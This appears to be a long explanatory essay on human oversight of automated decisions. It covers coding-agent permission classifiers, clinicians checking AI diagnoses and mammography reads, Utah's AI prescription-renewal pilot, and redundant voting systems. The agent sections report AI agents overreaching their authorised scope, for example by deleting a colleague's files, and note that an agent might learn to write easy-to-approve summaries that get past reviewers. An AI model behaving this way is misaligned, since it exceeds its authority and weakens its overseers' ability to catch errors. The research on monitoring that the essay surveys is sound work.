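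In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person then has to take over while the agent keeps attempting things the classifier flags as dangerous, and may have had little recent practice at judging them. But a prompt that appears after hours of silence may get more attention than the sixtieth prompt of the day.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its experiment does not show how well they would do this, because a planned review of one important change differs from a prompt that interrupts other work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed more when the task was ambiguous.

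### Repairing the check or replacing it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same human weaknesses but reach a different conclusion. They argue that extended use of agents wears down the attention, judgement and expertise needed to oversee them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They propose redesigning the work around the person and giving overseers' needs the same importance as the agent's capability.

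Some of their proposals change what the reviewer sees. An agent could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, or ask for the reviewer's own view before showing its recommendation. Other proposals are for employers, who could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves the output does not benefit from approving it.

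A careless approval can do more damage than letting an error through. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

The position paper acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance. It draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation and adds a few mechanisms of its own, so it doesn't show how much the full set of mechanisms would improve the review of agents.

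Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks and rotation would not be enough. Testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, and fatigue explains at most that drop. Even if a break fully restored a tired tester to the early level, that tester would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Giving people clearer information looks more promising. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The interface described every action in plain language. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

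That is far above 13.6%, but wording is only one of the differences. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, so people had more reason to expect it, and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue. Approving an action was not always a mistake either. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many users would probably welcome.

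Yan's experiment also tested a popular compromise, in which a machine handles the routine cases and a person sees only the doubtful ones. For a second group, a model approved 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all the overreach. This group saw fewer prompts, and a higher share of them deserved refusal, yet it blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who checked everything. A designer therefore cannot assume that fewer prompts will produce better scrutiny. The compromise might still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts, since so short a session left little fatigue to relieve.

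The strongest evidence for keeping people involved concerns what they do before the agent acts. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic checkers in Claude Code and two rival products. They recorded 143 actions that exceeded what the user was meant to have authorised, such as deleting a colleague's files during a clean-up. In 132 of them, neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned the limit that the action broke.

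When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The share of authorised actions that Claude Code's checker wrongly blocked also fell, from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model as the checker did not consistently reduce the misses. Even a stronger model cannot reliably enforce a restriction that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic's 89% figure covers only commands that are dangerous on their face, which a classifier can recognise without knowing what the user intended.

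Yang and colleagues took their statements of scope from the benchmark's answer key, but real users have to work out the limits themselves. Yan asked a third group to do something similar by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. When the requests arrived, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than the people who decided on each action individually.

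People therefore seem most useful when they set a limit the machine could not have known, and least useful as the last check on a stream of routine commands. The evidence supports replacing that check with a classifier for plainly dangerous commands. It supports fixing human oversight where a person can judge a plan or knows something about the task that nobody has written down, but designers still need a way to get people to commit to limits in advance.

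An organisation can also test its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people notice them, which is essentially what Anthropic's experiment did. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Planting errors only occasionally and revealing them afterwards might avoid that. The most useful measure is the share of errors missed by the automatic check that reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment, they caught 6 out of 116.

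## The clinician as final check on an AI diagnosis

Anthropic's testers had to judge commands in the middle of other work, whereas judgement is a large part of a clinician's job. Diagnosis also allows more time, so it is usually safe to wait for a person, except in strokes and some other emergencies. A radiologist can usually read a mammogram hours or days after the scan with little harm to the patient.

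A clinician who doubts an AI's answer can examine the patient or order another test. A biopsy, for example, tests tissue directly and does not rely on the software that flagged the scan, so it provides independent evidence of the kind the Patriot crew lacked. The clinician is also licensed and accountable for the decision, which is a reason to take the check seriously.

These advantages protect patients better against false alarms than against misses. If an AI flags a healthy breast and the radiologist agrees, further tests will usually correct the error. If both overlook a tumour, nobody orders a biopsy, and the error is discovered only when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening. To find out whether the check works, researchers therefore have to follow patients for years and count the cancers that screening missed.

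### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening had a redundant human check long before modern AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, the two radiologists read it independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then have to settle the result.

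*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers found within two years, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%, with no increase in false alarms.

The gain would have been larger if the two readers' mistakes had been unrelated. The first reader missed 36.3% of the cancers. If a second reader had missed the same share independently, both would have missed only about 13%, but double reading missed 26%. Some tumours are invisible on the image, and an arbitrator sometimes overrules a correct suspicion. Radiologists also tend to find the same images difficult. A second reader who knows the first one's verdict has a further reason to repeat the mistake, so a second reader is more useful when the two read separately.

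Double reading also takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. That shortage is the main practical reason to ask whether software could do part of the second reader's job.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read those with a score of 10.

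AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They mainly compared interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the cancers screening finds.

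| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

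The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that researchers fix in advance. The margin was 20% and the unfavourable end of the range was 18%, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts but is a stronger claim than the statistics can support.

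The difference in sensitivity was significant, but most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced within two years. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble. Harmless early growths are unlikely to explain all of the gain in sensitivity, because it held for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began.

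The MASAI trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can do the work of two. But it doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the software, since a team can improve simply because the software is usually right.

Norwegian data suggest that radiologists and software each find some cancers that the other does not flag. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers detected at screening and 45% of the interval cancers, so it might have drawn attention to many cancers that the radiologists had not found. But under MASAI's rule, 13% of the cancers they had found would have gone to a single reader, who would have known that the software had rated the risk as low.

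### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted mistakes in an AI's output to see whether 44 physicians in Pakistan would catch them. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that taught them to evaluate LLM output critically.

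Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The physicians had twelve minutes per case, relevant training and complete freedom to disagree with the advice, but they still missed many of the errors.

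Wrong information might have the same effect whatever its source. The trial did not test this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. No group worked without advice either, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

Any wrong advice might mislead physicians, not just an AI's, which weakens the case for calling the result automation bias. But a hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI's errors has a problem even if they would have believed a colleague just as readily. If physicians do accept any plausible advice, the remedy should reflect that, and a general warning about machines will probably help less than a sign that a particular recommendation may be wrong.

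In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing physicians how accurate an AI's recommendations are likely to be. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the averaged output of three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

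The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may have been easy for other models to spot, because the researchers made them by altering one model's advice. If all three rating models shared a natural mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust it more than they would without the signal. Even so, the result is encouraging, because machine redundancy strengthened a human check without replacing it.

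### What an explanation adds

Designers often assume that people will catch more errors if the AI explains itself. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also read an explanation written by an LLM.

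| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction alone | Prediction with LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Across all 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

The explanations made people more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors. Both were possible because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. At these rates, any AI that was right more than about 61% of the time would raise the average accuracy of people who read its explanations, even though they would be a poor safeguard against its mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of how well people serve as a final check.

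The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help added 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues credit the physicians' expertise, which let them test an explanation against what they already knew.

This may be too generous, because bad advice can't do much to lower the accuracy of a group that starts at 11.5%. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is more persuasive. A larger share of the students than of the physicians gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. The physicians who deferred to the AI in this way had done worse without it, so the clinicians who most need help may be the least able to check the AI.

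LLM explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, while the prediction alone raised it by 25.8. The difference was not statistically significant, and physicians who read the explanations had a better sense of when they themselves were right.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in an experiment with physicians, including radiologists. Physicians' diagnoses were 7.2 points more accurate when they saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only its answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

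The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't directly conflict. Their results may differ partly because a physician can check a chain of reasoning step by step, whereas many of the skin explanations relied on vague features, such as an irregular border, that a reader might or might not see in the same photograph. Designers should test an explanation on cases where the AI is wrong before counting it as a safety feature.

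### Doctors who have become used to the AI

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't practise may also apply to clinicians. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the AI system switched itself on or off according to the date. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, therefore worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months studied afterwards, they found one in 22.4%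 of the examinations they did without AI.

Loss of skill is one explanation for the decline, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the periods.

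Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier and found fewer of them.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

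Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests a way to reconcile their results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So the Polish decline, if AI caused it, may have been a temporary habit of looking less carefully rather than a lasting loss of ability.

That would be good news for a hospital that stops using AI, but it is less reassuring for one whose system suddenly breaks down. Its doctors, like the Polish group, would still be used to working with AI when they lost it.

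### Order, information and workload

The evidence is mixed on whether a clinician who checks an AI's diagnosis should decide before seeing it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after revising their answers. The 3-point difference in final scores was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size.

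The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians would usually have gained by following it closely. The higher score therefore doesn't show that they would have noticed when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders. But among physicians who read LLM explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore suit a hospital that wants higher average scores from an accurate system, but if the physician is there to catch errors, it is safer for them to judge the case independently first.

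The physician's opinion can also sway the AI. In a sample of 58 of Everett's cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI did this despite being instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A second opinion that repeats the first adds no redundancy, so it is better for both to work from the case alone and see each other's answers only after committing to their own.

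Breast screening has tried something close to this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had been suspicious. This performed better than conventional reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI also detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the trial's margin. The trial had no group of radiologists who could see the AI's result from the start, so it shows that independent reading works but not how much of the benefit comes from independence.

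When a physician compares their own diagnosis with the AI's, the most useful information is whatever the AI did not have. Xu's physicians saw only a photograph, but in a clinic they could have asked how long the rash had lasted, felt it and looked at the rest of the skin. A physician can use a warning about the particular case, like the traffic light in Qazi's second trial, to decide when to make these extra checks.

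The effort also takes time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. In MASAI's standard group, screening found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist would see roughly 200 women's scans for each cancer found. People lose vigilance in monotonous searches like this. Cutting the readings by 44% could help radiologists read the remaining scans more carefully, but only if managers don't fill the time with more scans.

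Asking the clinician to answer first adds work. Among Everett's physicians who followed the instructions, it took about 12 minutes a case, a minute and a half longer than starting with the AI's opinion. Six of the 43 physicians asked to answer first did not do so in every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answer. The study's physicians were volunteers in a supervised one-hour session, so clinicians with a full waiting room would probably skip the step more often. The software could prevent this by withholding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own.

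## Medical decisions made without a clinician's approval

Doctors do not approve every medical decision as it happens, and some treatments would fail if they had to. An implantable defibrillator, for example, is a battery-powered device that a surgeon places under the skin, usually with a wire running to the heart. It treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating. The patient passes out within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10% with each minute without a shock.

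### Seconds to deliver a shock

An implantable defibrillator times the gaps between heartbeats. If most of the recent gaps are too short, it charges, confirms that the dangerous rhythm is continuing and delivers a shock, often within 10 to 20 seconds of the rhythm starting. A cardiologist could not study the trace and approve the shock in that time, so they choose in advance the heart rate and duration that will trigger treatment, and review the device's recordings afterwards.

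Those settings matter because an unnecessary shock is painful and can do harm. MADIT-RIT, a trial with 1,500 patients that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, compared the usual settings with two that held back treatment more. One treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute, and the other used a longer delay before treatment, up to a minute for the slower rhythms. Both cut the rate of first inappropriate treatments by more than three-quarters, and the 200-beat setting also cut deaths by 55%. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so even here some waiting is harmless, and the device can wait without a doctor's involvement.

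The defibrillators on the walls of airports and offices deliver a similar shock, but most of them analyse the heart rhythm and then prompt a bystander to press the button. The bystander is already there and can see whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine cannot detect. Whether a person approves the shock therefore depends on who can act in time and what they know, not on whether the decision is medical.

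Software now also makes some medical decisions that could wait for a clinician, usually because clinicians are scarce. Scarcity is a weaker reason than lack of time, because a working human check is available and the software has to be compared with it.

### Screening without a human reader

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision for this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software then advises either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

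In the study behind the FDA's decision, which covered 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight. That can still be an improvement for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, and repeating the test each year gives another chance to find a disease that usually develops slowly. The FDA's narrow authorisation excluded, for example, pregnant patients and people who already had eye symptoms or had been treated for the disease. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

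Breast screening is a harder case, because many programmes already have two radiologists read each scan. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared two strategies on the same scans from 31,301 women, screened between March 2022 and January 2024. One was standard double reading. In the other, AI software classified low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The results were published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

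| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | – | 63.6% lower |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

MASAI, which kept at least one radiologist on every scan, cut readings by 44%. According to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the Córdoba strategy saved more work because about two-thirds of the scans had no human reader.

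The AI strategy failed its non-inferiority test on recalls, which rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). It recalled roughly 220 more women and found about 30 more cancers, so the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer hardly changed. The gain in detection came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, the strategy saved just as much work, but detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

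Higher detection doesn't prove that the cleared scans were free of cancer. Clearing a scan cannot find a tumour, so the additional cancers must have been found in the scans that radiologists still read, probably because the AI pointed out suspicious areas or because the radiologists had fewer normal scans to get through. These extra detections could hide cancers missed in the unread scans.

The paired design is well suited to detecting such a loss because radiologists in the standard strategy also read the scans that the AI had cleared. Any cancer they found there was one that the AI strategy would have missed. The design also protected the women, since none of them depended on the AI's clearance alone. But the overall detection rates give only the net difference. Roughly 200 cancers with standard reading and 230 with AI could mean that the AI strategy found the same 200 and 30 more, or that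 it missed 20 of them and found 50 others. A screening programme needs to know which of these happened before it decides whether to stop reading low-risk scans.

Neither strategy's count includes cancers that both missed. Follow-up can reveal those cancers, but unlike MASAI's follow-up, it cannot compare the interval cancers each strategy would have left, because a woman whose cancer was found by either strategy could be treated.

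### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions under a plan to phase out physician approval. Doctronic, the company behind the system, signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend some state rules for a limited trial.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and the system either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. Each renewal costs $4.

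The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases and originally counted the first 250 patients across all drugs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to phase two.

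| Phase | Renewals covered | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 in each drug group | All of them, before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All of them, afterwards |
| Three | Later renewals | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

Phase one keeps a human in the loop. From phase two, no physician sees a routine prescription renewal before it goes out, but a physician who later finds a mistake can still contact the patient. A pharmacist also receives each renewal, marked as AI-generated, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

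Counting each drug group separately is a sensible change, because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the system will renew blood thinners correctly. Even within one group, however, 250 reviews will reveal a common error but can easily miss a rare one.

### The pilot's results so far

About three months after the launch, the office said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where its physicians and the AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

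Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 91% is the more informative figure. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also send a sample of approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have had no way to tell if it had failed to ask about something important.

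Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's refusals and thought the other 31% unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients by reducing needless referrals, but it could also let through more renewals that a physician should have stopped. The earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to the adjusted system.

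The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. On 22 October 2026 KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to the summary of these figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the earlier results. Many requests probably ended before the AI reached a recommendation, perhaps because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold, at most two drug groups can have reached 250 by the end of September.

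Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the reviewed renewals. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but physicians currently approve every renewal, so that record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. The 13 cases are better evidence of what the AI might do alone. In phase two, a physician would have reviewed those renewals only after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

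### The doctors' objections

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

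The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It adds that medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand and that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two. The first argument answers the board only for phase one, because the pilot is designed to end that physician review afterward.

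A May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) makes a better case by comparing the AI with how renewals really happen. Covering clinicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. If the usual human check is that brief, replacing it may do little harm. But the memo acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and the pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals, so nobody yet knows whether the AI makes more mistakes than the ordinary process.

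The most serious objection is that the AI works from incomplete data. A dispensing record lists the drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood tests, their blood pressure or a hospital's recent decision to stop a drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A patient whose kidneys are failing without symptoms could answer every question honestly and still receive an unsuitable drug.

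In its memo, the state accepted that such records matter most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot treats. But it advised against requiring access to them, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and might lose the service. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined.

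The memo also argues that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Doctors use blood tests to manage both. The memo itself proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

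Other critics object mainly to how Utah is testing automated renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that renewing stable medication is less risky than diagnosis, but argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that AI systems should meet common standards of competence before they treat patients, much as doctors must qualify for a licence. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that flaws in how Doctronic collects data could mean that patients are harmed and the state learns nothing reliable. A more favourable commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), calls the pilot a "measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

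Staged withdrawal is a reasonable way to test such a system, because physicians can catch its early mistakes before they reach patients. It works only if someone is willing to stop the process when the results are poor, and if the physicians can find errors that the AI cannot.

### What replaces the clinician's approval

In each of these systems, some decisions take effect without a clinician's approval while others still go to a person.

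| System | Decided without a clinician | Sent to a clinician | How a wrong decision may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | Whether to shock | Settings beforehand | Device recordings, symptoms |
| Diabetic eye screening | No referral this year | Suspected disease | Next screening, symptoms |
| AITIC's AI strategy | Low-risk scan is normal | All other scans | Next screening, symptoms |
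| Doctronic from phase two | Renewal of a listed drug | Refusals and doubtful cases | Later review, pharmacist, patient |

A narrow scope limits the harm a wrong decision can do. Doctronic's system cannot start a drug or change a dose, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. Exclusions remove the cases where an error would be most dangerous or hardest to notice. Utah barred controlled substances from the start. After doctors raised concerns, it also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

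Referral rules send some patients back to a clinician. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the state's memo proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery before every refill, and refer the patient to a physician if they answer yes to any question. It also proposed a physician visit at about 90 days, with a check of kidney function. The visit is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the patient or the AI noticing that anything is wrong.

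Later audits measure how often the system errs, but they protect few individual patients. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 are wrong. A 5% random sample has about a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. With either sample, at least nine out of ten wrong renewals would go unexamined on average. Reviewers could improve the odds by concentrating on riskier drugs, and would learn more by obtaining the patient's medical records instead of rereading the AI's conversation.

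Sampling would work even less well for cleared mammograms, because cancers among them should be very rare and some are invisible on the scan. A screening programme would do better to check every cleared woman against later cancer diagnoses, although the results would come too late for the women whose cancers were missed.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October, including one for first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health, the company running the acne pilot, may diagnose only mild cases and prescribe only approved topical treatments. A mistake with an acne cream is usually easy to reverse, but the AI has to make the diagnosis, whereas in a renewal a clinician has already made it. Doctronic's results are therefore weak evidence of how well Nolla's AI will perform.

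## How redundant machines detect and survive failures

Utah's audits will mostly catch wrong prescription renewals after they have gone out, which is tolerable when somebody can still phone the patient. An aircraft or a driverless car has to handle a fault before the fault causes harm, usually faster than a person could. Engineers build such systems with several channels, each a complete path from sensing to action, and a method for deciding which channel to trust.

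### Copies that vote

The simplest method is to run the same calculation on several computers and compare the answers. If two computers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third. When the answers are measurements, the system can take the middle one. If three altimeters read 1,000, 1,010 and 4,000 metres, the system uses 1,010 and discards the outlier.

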